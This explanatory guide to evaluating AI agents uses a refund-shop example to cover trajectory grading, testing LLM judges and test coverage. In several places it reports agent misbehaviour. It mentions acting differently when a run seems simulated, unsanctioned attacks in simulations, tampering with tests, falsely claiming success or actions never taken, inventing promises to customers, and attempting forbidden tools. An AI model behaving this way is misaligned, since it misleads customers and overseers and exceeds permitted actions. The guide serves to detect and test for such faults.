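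Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. So if the refund shop's agent skips the eligibility check and writes that the customer is probably fictitious, the shop should still record a fault. The shop also can't replace its tests with an interview, because an agent may say that it would always check eligibility and then not do it.

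Reading trajectories afterwards finds this kind of harm too late to prevent it, so the test environment also has to contain the agent, as the shop's copy of its systems does. AISI is now adding tighter controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action during a run. In September, AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of the same kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

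### Why runs fail

Output grading can show that 60 runs ended wrongly, but not what went wrong in them. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from October 2025, describes what the institute learned from analysing 6,390 transcripts of security tests. The tests covered nine models and 71 tasks, an average of ten attempts per model at each task.

Some of the failures had little to do with ability. One agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. Several agents gave up on hard tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said in effect that the task was impossible with the information provided. AISI had also told the agents to call a tool on every turn, but two of them did so on fewer than half of their turns.

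These models are now old and all ran in the same type of agent software, so the percentages probably don't describe current agents. But the same distinctions still apply. A test of dangerous abilities that counts a refusal as inability will make a model look safer than it is. The shop needs to know why its agent failed to choose the right repair, because clearer instructions might help an agent that misreads the policy but won't help one whose replies the supplier's filter keeps blocking.

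A run can also end before the agent reaches the part of the task that the team wants to test. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tasks in which an agent must find a piece of information, do some other work, and then use the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, and checkpoints in the trajectory showed that in many of the failed runs it had never found the information. Without the checkpoints, these failures would have looked like poor memory. The researchers then gave it a hint about the step where it seemed to get stuck. Across 92 matched setups, it found the information in 95.4% of runs with the hint, compared with 65.5% of runs with an irrelevant message of the same length.

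In a repeat of the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect. So a team can't assume that a diagnosis still holds after it changes the model, even if the task and the software stay the same.

Shao and colleagues studied failures, but the same reasoning applies to passes. In some runs of the shop's 12 cases about another customer's order, the agent might fail to find the order and escalate for that reason. The end state would be correct, but the agent would have had no opportunity to pay the wrong person. Only passes in which it found the order are evidence that it refuses, and the shop has to look at the trajectories to count them.

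### Choosing a method

Output grading can be enough when the agent's steps are reversible, contained and cost little to run. A coding agent usually meets these conditions if it works in a private copy of a project and an engineer reviews its changes. The number of edits it tried matters little, as long as the tests can detect a partial fix.

Trajectory grading is necessary when even one step can do harm by itself, break a rule or produce the right result by luck. Most of the refund agent's steps are harmless, but it sends money that the shop may not get back, and it must check eligibility. Steps that only read data can also break rules. If the agent opens another customer's order while looking for the right one, it sees private information but leaves the database unchanged.

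A few rules in code cover the shop's most important steps, so trajectory grading doesn't require an LLM judge to read everything. The end-state check should also stay, because the duplicate payment in CRM-Agent-Bench passed every check on the required steps.

| Situation | Example | How to grade it |
|---|---|---|
| The team can undo every step, and the steps are cheap and stay inside a closed environment | A coding agent drafts changes for an engineer to review | Output grading, with tests that catch partial fixes |
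| A step has an effect that is hard to reverse | The agent pays a refund | End-state check on everything that changed, plus rules in code for that step |
| The procedure requires a step | The agent must check eligibility before paying | Rule in code on the order of the tool calls and the result of the check |
| A step can break a rule without changing anything | The agent opens another customer's order | Rule in code on which records the agent may read |
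| The agent could mislead someone | The agent quotes a price or promises a date | LLM judge that compares the messages with the tool results |
| The agent could pass by luck or by cheating | The agent guesses repeatedly or tampers with the tests | Output grading, plus reading a sample of the passing runs |
| The agent could reach people or systems outside the test | The agent has internet access | Containment and live monitoring before any run, then a search of every trajectory |
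| A good agent could find a route or an ending that nobody expected | The agent upgrades a ticket in order to change it | End-state check and rules instead of a fixed list of calls, plus reading failed runs before counting them |

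## Checking that the graders are right

The shop now plans to use three graders for the refund agent: code that compares the end state with the expected one, code that looks for an eligibility check before each refund, and an LLM judge that compares the agent's messages with the tool results. Any of them can be wrong, so the team tests each one on runs whose correct verdicts are already known and counts its mistakes.

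Suppose the team has 200 such runs, 40 faulty and 160 faultless. The LLM judge flags 36 of the faulty runs and 8 of the faultless ones. Three measures describe the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of faulty runs that the grader flags: 36 of 40, or 90%. Many papers call it recall.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of faultless runs that the grader flags: 8 of 160, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are really faulty: 36 of 44, or 82%.

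Overall accuracy is less useful. A judge that passed every run would be right about 80% of these runs without finding a single fault.

### Labels from people

The correct verdicts usually come from experts who read the runs. Experts also make mistakes, so a careful team has two of them label the same runs independently and measures how often they agree. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two annotators did this for 1,000 agent runs, a quarter of them customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. They marked each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, and agreed on 89.1% of them.

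Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If two supervisors each passed a random 95% of runs without reading them, they would still agree on 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two careless supervisors would get a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Fan and colleagues report 0.767, which implies that their annotators would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators who picked the step that decided a coding agent's failure reached 0.73.

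Annotators can also be swayed by a model's opinion. Fan and colleagues gave their annotators suggested labels from three language models, then had a separate group label 100 of the runs without the suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier, but 84% is slightly below 89.1%, so some influence is possible. The shop can avoid this influence by having its supervisors label runs before they see the judge's verdicts.

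Collecting expert labels takes longest when faults are rare. Only about 5% of the refund agent's runs skipped the eligibility check, so a supervisor would have to read about 800 runs to find 40 examples.

### Planted faults and matched faultless runs

A team can get faulty runs faster by making them. It can copy a correct run, such as a refund for a cracked kettle, and change one step, for example by deleting the eligibility check. Nobody has to label the result, because the team knows what is wrong and where. For decades, software engineers have used this method, called mutation testing, to check their tests.

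Grading the original run as well shows whether the judge would have flagged it without the fault. Phan and colleagues tested their judges only on failed runs, so they could not measure how often the judges flag runs without a fault. Their judges flagged 72% to 90% of 29 failed shop runs, depending on the model, but a judge that flagged every run would have scored 100%.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge. It flagged 397 of 400 runs, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

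Paired discrimination makes the comparison directly:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their matched faultless runs flagged

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that can't tell a faulty run from its faultless original scores 0, no matter how many faults it flags. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.01.

### The trajectory-judge experiment

Mohammadi's experiment used a simulated support desk with the same seven tools as the refund agent and a similar procedure. A fixed script handled every request correctly, producing 100 faultless runs. A program then planted one fault in a copy of a run and replayed the calls so that the tool results matched the changed step. Mohammadi made 50 faulty runs for each of six fault types, which brought the total to 400 runs with exact labels. The set also included the faultless original for 251 of the 300 faulty runs.

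Qwen 2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a workstation, then judged the runs in two ways. As the reply-only judge, it received the customer's request and the agent's final reply, with an instruction not to treat unseen steps as evidence of a fault. As the step judge, it received every thought, tool call and result, with an instruction to check each step against the procedure. Eight rules written in code also graded the runs. The table gives the share of runs each grader flagged.

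| Planted fault | Did the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step judge | Rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds an amount the check did not authorise | No | 76% | 100% | 100% |
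| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| None (faultless runs) | | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The reply-only judge's 74% on skipped checks does not come from detecting them. The reply in each of those runs was identical to the reply in the faultless original, so the judge gave both the same verdict. Its paired discrimination was 0 on all four faults that left the reply unchanged.

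The sensitivities differ because the judge's false alarms depended on the type of request. It flagged 13 of 17 faultless full-price refunds, but none of the 50 faultless runs in which the agent escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Mohammadi could plant a skipped check only where a refund was due, and the judge raised many false alarms there. A team that looked only at sensitivity would therefore overestimate the judge's ability to spot skipped checks.

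Grouping the faults by their effect on the end state doesn't fix this. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that made the end state wrong, but its paired discrimination on them was only 0.39. All of that discrimination came from runs in which the agent stopped early.

The step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 faultless runs, but it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. Mohammadi used four invented sentences. The judge flagged all eight runs in which the sentence offered a €10 voucher as an apology, but only one of the 42 runs with the other three. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, which no tool result mentioned. The judge approved all six steps and gave its verdict with 92% confidence. These misses matter because the shop wanted an LLM judge mainly to catch false statements to customers.

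Asking the same judge three times and taking the majority verdict tripled the cost with no measurable improvement. The majority missed 42 of the invented promises, and in 32 of those cases the judge did not flag the run in any of its three verdicts, because voting removes random mistakes but not those the judge makes every time.

The reply-only judge's zero follows from what it was given, so any judge that sees only the request and the reply should also get zero. The other numbers are much less general because they come from one simulated desk, small models and four invented sentences. A judge that raises no false alarms on 100 runs could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, at 95% confidence.

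Planted faults can also be easier to spot than real ones. Mohammadi used Qwen 2.5 14B as the agent for 60 runs, and the code found faults in 13 of them, all cases of stopping early. A step judge flagged six of these, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same session. The planted ones all ended with the same holding message, while the seven real ones it missed ended with replies that sounded like solutions. Thirteen runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the shop should include real faults from its own agent in any test of its judge.

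### What the judge sees and what the team asks

The step judge had two advantages over the reply-only judge, more evidence and a different instruction. In October, Mohammadi wrote down the predictions and then tested all four combinations of evidence and instruction with the same model to separate their effects. The table gives the paired discrimination on the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged.

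| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

No instruction could make up for missing evidence, but the instruction still mattered when the judge had the evidence. When the judge saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it caught all 100 refunds that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented products and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. For invented promises, the judge was unreliable under either instruction, scoring 0.26 and 0.18 even when it saw every step.

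The October tests also ran on a newer version of the software that serves the model. With the same model and instructions, the reply-only judge flagged 23 of the 100 faultless runs instead of 33. Its sensitivity to the four faults that left the reply unchanged fell from a range of 34–76% to 20–26%. A team's measurements of a judge therefore apply only to the exact setup the team tested, including the serving software.

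### How stronger judges compare with people

Larger models do better than Mohammadi's, though they still disagree with experts often.

For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labeled 1,302 runs by agents that used websites. In a subset of runs that were labeled twice, the experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 LLM judges was accurate enough to decide a release, because at most 70% of the runs that any judge passed had succeeded. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and passed the run. A team can check for this problem by removing the agent's reasoning from the record and seeing whether the verdicts change.

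Those judges used older models such as GPT-4o. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan and colleagues tested 20 newer judge configurations. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, while the annotators agreed with each other 89.1% of the time. It correctly identified the first wrong step, or that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. On the customer-service runs, the figures were 83.4% of steps and 63.6% of runs. Even the strongest judges tended to mark too many steps as correct, so a release team should expect more missed faults than the overall accuracy suggests.

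Progress has been slowest on finding every error in a long run and naming its type. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 runs in which annotators marked 841 errors. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for getting both the location and the type right. More than a year later, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, gave the same runs to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which scored 13% and 14% on a single pass. When the researchers repeatedly told the models to look for evidence they hadn't examined, the scores rose to 15% and 21%.

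Some of the remaining gap may come from the labels. Raj and colleagues suspect that the error types overlap and that human labels for such long records contain mistakes. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026) compared only which types of error occurred in each run, not where they occurred, and found that a GPT-5 judge agreed only moderately with the *TRAIL* labels (F1 of 0.46 to 0.50).

Prompting a judge to keep searching doesn't always help. Raj and colleagues also tested judges on 29 failed shop runs from τ-bench, asking them to find the step that caused each failure. GPT-5.5 found it in 31% of runs on the first pass and 24% after three more rounds of prompting, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 41% to 38%. A judge can read these short runs completely the first time, so further prompting mostly led the judges to change their answers. The refund agent's runs are short too, so the shop should use a single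 pass.

Judging each step separately may help more, but the evidence comes from Deepchecks, a company with a product to sell. Its paper, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), tests a system that gives a judge one step at a time and adds some checks on the whole run. When GPT-5.4 read the whole record at once, 29% and 7% of the error locations it reported were correct on the two halves of *TRAIL*. Within the Deepchecks system, 82% and 86% were correct. Missed errors don't lower this score. Annotators had marked errors in 575 of the 1,987 steps, so a judge that flagged every step would score about 29%.

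A release decision usually requires knowing only whether a run was faulty, which is easier to judge than where each error occurred and what kind it was. The shop's judge may therefore score much higher than these results, but the shop has to test it on its own runs to find out.

### Checking without a judge

GroundEval, Flynt's method, uses code to check an agent's evidence. In one example, an agent had to find out whether someone had created a certain page in a company's records. It replied that nobody had, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Two LLM judges, Kimi K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored the reply 0.90 and 0.85, while GroundEval scored it 0.

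This comparison is unfair to the judges, because they saw only the question and the reply, while the code had the tool record and the correct answer. Mohammadi's reply-only judge had the same disadvantage. Code does have an advantage in another of Flynt's examples, which depended on access rights. The agent had to decide whether an HR employee could have known about a design discussion, and it read meeting transcripts that someone in that role had no right to see. The code counted seven violations by comparing each call with a list of permissions. A judge would need the same list, and once the team has written it down, code can apply it without error.

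Flynt supports the method with worked examples and average scores, but not with measurements of sensitivity and false alarms. Rules need those measurements too, and a rule can look perfect if the team tests it only on runs that follow the script it came from. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every case of four fault types and no cases of the other two. A ninth rule, requiring the standard sequence of calls, caught all 50 repeated lookups with no false alarms on the scripted runs. But with a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

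In *AgentRewardBench*, 84% of the runs passed by the benchmarks' own rules were successful, a higher share than for any LLM judge. But the rules passed only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful, compared with 83% for the LLM judge whose passes were most often correct.

Mohammadi's step judge approved most of the invented promises, so the shop should check the agent's messages with a separate judge that lists each promise in a reply and names any tool result that supports it. Mohammadi didn't test such a judge. Before relying on it, the shop should test it on replies containing invented promises in many wordings, and on true statements that sound similar.

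### Precision when faults are rare

Precision depends on how common faults are, so a team can't carry it over from a test set full of planted faults to ordinary runs. The formula is:

precision = (fault share × sensitivity) ÷ (fault share × sensitivity + faultless share × false-alarm rate)

The judge in the opening example had a sensitivity of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a precision of 82% on a set where 20% of runs were faulty. If 5% of runs are faulty, its precision falls to 49%, because its false alarms outnumber the faulty runs it catches. The table shows what several judges would flag in 1,000 runs, 50 of them faulty.

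| Judge | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Faulty runs flagged | Faultless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 90% | 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| Same, with fewer false alarms | 90% | 1% | 45 | 10 | 83% |
| Mohammadi's step judge, as measured | 86% | 0% | 43 | 0 | 100% |
| Mohammadi's step judge, worst case | 86% | 3.6% | 43 | 34 | 55% |
| Mohammadi's reply-only judge | 61% | 33% | 31 | 314 | 9% |

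Both rows for the step judge are consistent with the same experiment, because 100 faultless runs were too few to show whether nearly half of the judge's flags would be false alarms in ordinary use. A precision of 55% may be acceptable if a person reviews every flag, but if flags automatically count against the agent, false alarms could block a good release.

### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

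A team that knows its grader's error rates can correct the count. The grader flags some faulty runs and some faultless ones:

flag rate = fault rate × sensitivity + (1 − fault rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the fault rate gives:

fault rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 flags 54 of the refund agent's 940 runs with a correct end state, a flag rate of 0.0574. The estimated fault rate is (0.0574 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0533, or about 50 runs, which matches the shop's code count. The correction doesn't identify which runs are faulty. About 45 of the 54 flags are right, nine are false alarms, and the judge has missed about five faulty runs.

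Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Researchers now use it for LLM judges. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers compared its verdicts with known labels on 164 pairs, found a sensitivity of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, and used these rates to correct its counts across 65,704 pairs.

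The estimate depends on how accurately the two error rates were measured. If the shop's 1% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 100 faultless runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The estimated number of faulty runs would then range from about 60 down to 3. With ten false alarms in 1,000 faultless runs, the range narrows to between 42 and 55.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for dividing the labelling between faulty and faultless runs. When most runs pass, the false-alarm rate matters more, because it applies to far more runs. For the shop's judge, the formula suggests labelling about five faultless runs for every faulty one.

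They also compare using a judge with having experts label a sample of the test runs directly. Suppose 5% of runs are faulty and a judge is equally accurate on faulty and faultless runs. By their formula, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of runs, it has to be right about 96% of the time before the corrected estimate is more precise than one that uses the same number of expert labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on a benchmark of chatbot preferences was accurate enough to beat direct labelling. For a few hundred short refund runs, reading a sample may well be better.

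The correction has several other weak points:

- The formula fails when the judge can barely distinguish faulty runs from faultless ones, as the researchers behind *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warn. It divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. For Mohammadi's reply-only judge, that difference is 0.28, so an error of one point in the flag rate becomes an error of 3.5 points in the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists as a condition that sensitivity must exceed the false-alarm rate, which rules out the Llama judge that flagged almost everything.
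- Sensitivity depends on which faults occur. Mohammadi's step judge averaged 86% because the six fault types were equally common. If an agent's only fault were inventing promises, the judge's sensitivity would be 18%, and a correction based on 86% would make the agent look far better than it is.
- The error rates must be the same in the test as when the team measured them. A new version of the judge, its instructions or its serving software calls for a new measurement.

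Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the share of faulty runs differs between the labelled set and the test, while several alternatives become biased. The shop can therefore fill its labelled set with planted faults, as long as these resemble the agent's own faults.

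## Choosing test cases and measuring what they cover

Even a perfect grader can assess only the runs it receives. The refund agent's 200 test cases determine which customers, orders and problems appear in its 1,000 runs, so they limit what the results can show.

The distinction between operational and debug testing also applies to choosing cases, and a release decision needs both kinds. Operational cases mirror real use, so evaluators can estimate a success rate from them. Debug cases target rare or dangerous situations to find out what can go wrong.

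### Matching the mix of real requests

The shop's 87% bar applies to the requests it will actually receive, so the mix of cases matters as well as the agent's results on each kind. The agent met the success rule in 890 of 1,000 runs. Suppose the results broke down like this:

| Kind of request | Cases | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 120 | 564 of 600 | 94% |
| Everything else | 80 | 326 of 400 | 81.5% |

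Damaged goods make up 60% of these cases. If they made up only 40% of the shop's real mail, the expected success rate would be 0.4 × 94% + 0.6 × 81.5% = 86.5%, and the agent would miss the bar with the same test results.

A team can correct for a skewed mix in this way if it has enough cases of each kind, but it can't correct for a kind of request that is missing from the tests. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match how people use an agent.

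The shop deliberately included its 12 cases about another customer's order. They make up 6% of the set, but such requests are probably much rarer in the mail. The shop should therefore weight these cases by their real frequency when it calculates the success rate, and also report their results separately as evidence about one danger.

### Where cases come from

Teams draw cases from four main sources, and each one has blind spots.

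| Source | Example for the refund agent | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requests on day 30 and day 31 of a 30-day limit | Situations the policy's author didn't think of |
| Logs of real requests | A random sample of last month's mail | Rare events |
| Past failures | A complaint about a refund paid twice | Faults that nobody reported |
| Hazard analysis | Two customers with the same name | Harms that the analysts didn't imagine |

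Anthropic advises teams to start with the checks developers already do by hand before each release, then draw on the bug tracker and support queue, prioritizing the failures that affect users most.

Logs are the best source of test cases that mirror real use, provided the team samples them at random. The agent will ask different questions from the employee who handled a logged conversation, so the team can't just replay it. Instead, the team can take the customer's situation from the log and have a language model play the customer, as τ-bench does. Customers may also write differently to a machine than to a person, so the shop's logs only approximate the requests the agent will receive. After release, real requests to the agent can supply new cases.

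Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works backwards to the events that could cause it. The shop's worst harm is a refund to the wrong person. A stranger might quote someone else's order number, but an honest customer could cause the same error by mistyping a digit. Two customers might also share a name, so that the search returns both records and the agent picks the wrong one. Each of these events can become a test case, even if none appears in a sample of ordinary mail.

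### Requests to grant and requests to refuse

A test set needs cases where the agent should act and cases where it should not. When Anthropic built tests for web search in Claude, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If every question had needed a search, an agent that searched for everything would have done well. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the instructions and the tests.

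In the shop's set, a refund is due in 138 cases and not due in 62. In 34 of the 138, the customer should get only part of the price. An agent that paid every request in full would be right in at most 104 cases (52%), and one that refused every request would be right in at most 62 (31%).

Pairs of cases that differ in one fact are especially useful. For example, the customer with the cracked kettle could write the same message in two cases, one with a replacement already on its way and one without. An agent that skips the eligibility check will pay in both, and the end-state check will catch the wrong payment.

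### Cases that lose their value

A test case becomes less useful once its answer reaches the agent. The answer may be in the model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, or developers may tune the agent on the case. Someone can also leak the answer by accident, for instance by copying the case into the agent's instructions as an example.

To check whether the agent or its developers have learned the test cases, a team can write new versions with different names, amounts and wording but the same difficulty. A clear drop in the score on the new versions suggests that they have. A team that rents its model should also find out whether the supplier is allowed to train on its requests.

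Cases can also become too easy. Anthropic notes that once an agent passes every solvable task, a test set can still show a decline but not an improvement. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's coding tests allowed only one attempt and didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks.

A high score is less of a problem in a test set that mirrors real use, because a good agent should pass most ordinary requests. In a set meant to find faults, a high score means the team needs harder cases.

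### The refund agent's grid

To find out what its 200 cases left untested, the shop listed the facts about a request that should change what the agent does. It chose three:

- **Refund route.** The money goes back to a card or, for orders paid with a gift card, becomes store credit.
- **Eligibility state.** The order qualifies for a full refund, qualifies for a partial refund, is too late, or has already been replaced.
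- **Requester.** The person writing placed the order, or is asking about another customer's order.

Two routes, four states and two kinds of requester give 16 combinations. The table shows how many cases the shop has for each.

| State of the order | Own order, card | Own order, store credit | Another customer's order, card | Another customer's order, store credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund due | 74 | 30 | 5 | 3 |
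| Partial refund due | 24 | 10 | 2 | **0** |
| Too late | 34 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Already replaced | 2 | 1 | **0** | **0** |

The cases fill 13 of the 16 combinations, or 81%. All three empty ones involve another customer's order.

The most worrying gap is the partial refund in store credit. Money is due on that order, so the requester's identity is the only reason to refuse. In the other two empty combinations, the shop has already replaced the goods, so an agent could correctly refuse without noticing that the wrong person was asking.

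A combination that has test cases may still have too few. Only three cases, or 15 runs, involve customers whose goods the shop has already replaced. These are the customers an agent would overpay if it skipped the eligibility check. The agent made the check in all 15 runs, but it skipped it in 50 of the 690 runs where a refund was due, or about 7%. If it skipped the check equally often for replaced goods, and the runs were independent, it would still make the check in all 15 runs about a third of the time.

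The grid also leaves out any fact that the shop didn't choose, such as two customers sharing a name. Adding facts makes the grid grow quickly. Including two languages, three ways of contacting the shop, and whether an order has one item or several would raise the 16 combinations to 192.

Testers often settle for covering pairs instead, which means that any two values appear together in at least one case. The shop's grid has 20 such pairs, and its cases cover 19. No case involves another customer's order that the shop has already replaced. Covering pairs takes far fewer cases, but it can leave larger combinations untested. The shop never tested a partial refund in store credit on another customer's order, but every pair in that combination counts as covered because it occurs in some other case.

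### Tools, paths and states

Code can calculate some coverage measures directly from trajectories. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five. The first is tool coverage:

tool coverage = number of different tools used in the test runs ÷ number of tools available

The table applies all five measures to the refund agent, with invented figures for paths and boundaries.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Refund agent |
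|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used ÷ tools available | 7 ÷ 7 = 100% |
| Decision paths | Different sequences of actions seen ÷ estimated number possible | 40 ÷ 52 = 77% |
| States | 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of different situations reached and λ the number expected | 1 − e^(−13/16) = 56% |
| Boundaries | Extreme tool inputs tried ÷ all extreme inputs | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |
| Models | Models tested ÷ models the agent has to support | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% |

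Tool coverage is easy to satisfy. One correct run of the kettle case uses six of the seven tools, and a run that escalates to a colleague uses the seventh, so two cases can reach 100% coverage. As Bhardwaj notes, the measure also ignores how the agent uses a tool. Boundary coverage is meant to help with this by counting extreme inputs, such as a refund of $0 or of the full order price.

For path coverage, the team needs to know how many paths are possible, which nobody can count directly. Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen:

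estimated paths = d + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Here d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If 40 different paths were seen, 12 of them once and 6 twice, the estimate is 40 + 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 52.

If the next run takes a new path, the estimate rises to about 55 and coverage falls from 77% to 74%, even though the team has now tested more. The measure also counts faulty paths, so refunding without an eligibility check adds to the number of paths seen.

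State coverage depends on λ, which the team has to choose. If the shop sets λ to 16, its number of combinations, reaching all of them gives a state coverage of only 63%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that estimating λ requires testing the agent first, which is circular.

AgentAssay combines the five measures with a geometric mean, which gives the refund agent 73%. Two of the scores are perfect because the shop uses one model and has few tools, so they are weak evidence that the tests are thorough. Without them, the mean would be 60%. If overall coverage is below a minimum, AgentAssay sends the release to a person for review even when every test has passed. This is sensible because low coverage is good evidence that something is untested.

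Higher coverage has not been proven to find more faults in agents. Bhardwaj predicts that it does and says an experiment confirms this. The experiment tested five models on three kinds of task, with 5,250 runs in all, but the published results cover tokens, cost and response times and include no coverage scores. Tests that plant faults in the agents are still in preparation.

### Hand-offs and forbidden tools

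Some systems divide the work among several agents that hand requests to one another. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) represents such a system as a graph and lists what the tests should exercise: each agent, each tool an agent may use, each tool an agent must not use, and each hand-off. Its airline example has two tools and three agents, one each for sorting requests, answering questions and changing seats. Even this small system has 13 items to test.

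The method was applied to 403 items across ten systems built with OpenAI's agent software. For each item, a language model wrote a customer request that didn't name the tool or agent involved. Code then checked whether the intended event had occurred. If it hadn't, the model was shown what had happened and tried again, up to five times. One hand-off to a Spanish-speaking agent took four attempts because the first agent kept answering the customer itself.

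| What the request tried to trigger | Triggered | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a tool it may use | 45 | 65 | 69% |
| An agent hands over to another agent | 31 | 41 | 76% |
| An agent tries to use a forbidden tool | 23 | 248 | 9% |

Requests written to reach the permitted tools and hand-offs still missed 30 of the 106. Many of those 30 needed two hand-offs or involved specialists with overlapping jobs. Others were missed because the test software couldn't call some items that the systems listed as tools.

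The 23 attempts to use a forbidden tool are real faults that a test of permitted behaviour would miss. For example, when asked for recent viral posts, a social-media agent tried a web search it wasn't allowed to make. The other 225 results are weak evidence of safety, because the agent may have followed the restriction or the request may have given it no reason to use the forbidden tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test once and used GPT-4.1 mini both to write the requests and to act as the agent, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

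The refund agent works alone, so this method adds little to its tool coverage. It would be more useful if the shop split the job between an agent that talks to customers and one that pays refunds. The shop could then forbid the first agent to pay anyone and test whether it ever tries.

### The software around the model

An agent's software has to interpret whatever the model writes. It might issue a refund if the output contains a complete refund request, or prompt the model again if the request is incomplete. Each of these decisions is a branch in the code, which developers can test with scripted model replies.

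In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the code that depends on model output is tested in ten popular open-source agents, including OpenHands and OpenClaw. This code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches. On average, the existing tests ran only 44% of those lines and 41% of those branches. Line coverage ranged from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code, whose developers had built reusable tools for producing realistic scripted replies.

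They also examined 700 decision points in this code. The tests tried every outcome at 26% of them, some but not all outcomes at 25%, and no outcomes at 50%. Coverage was highest in code that handles tool calls, where 38% of decision points were fully tested, compared with 18% in error-recovery code and 14% in the code that coordinates the agent's work. The low figure for error recovery is unfortunate because that code runs when something has already gone wrong.

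Xiong and colleagues then planted small faults in the code. The existing tests caught 34% of them on average. About 38% were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that counts as covered because the tests ran it, but the tests still passed.

Targeting uncovered code finds real bugs. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which writes tests for uncovered code that depends on model output. It detected 43 of 250 known past bugs, compared with 2 for the best existing tool, but still missed most of them. It also found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, 69 of which the developers had confirmed.

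The refund shop could use scripted replies to test how its software handles a refund amount written as "forty-two" or two refund requests in one message. These tests cost little and are repeatable because they don't call the model. They can't show how often the model would write such a reply, so they don't replace the 1,000 runs.

Coverage can also apply to written requirements. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon and Chenouard, 2026) studies programs that a language model generates from a task description. It uses the model's attention, the mechanism that links parts of a text, to estimate how much of the description a set of tests exercises. Tests written using this measure as a guide uncovered over 30% more faults than tests guided by ordinary code coverage. This result may not carry over from generated programs to an agent's behaviour. The shop can apply the same idea by hand, numbering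 the rules in its refund policy and noting which cases depend on each one.

### Listing unsafe tool calls

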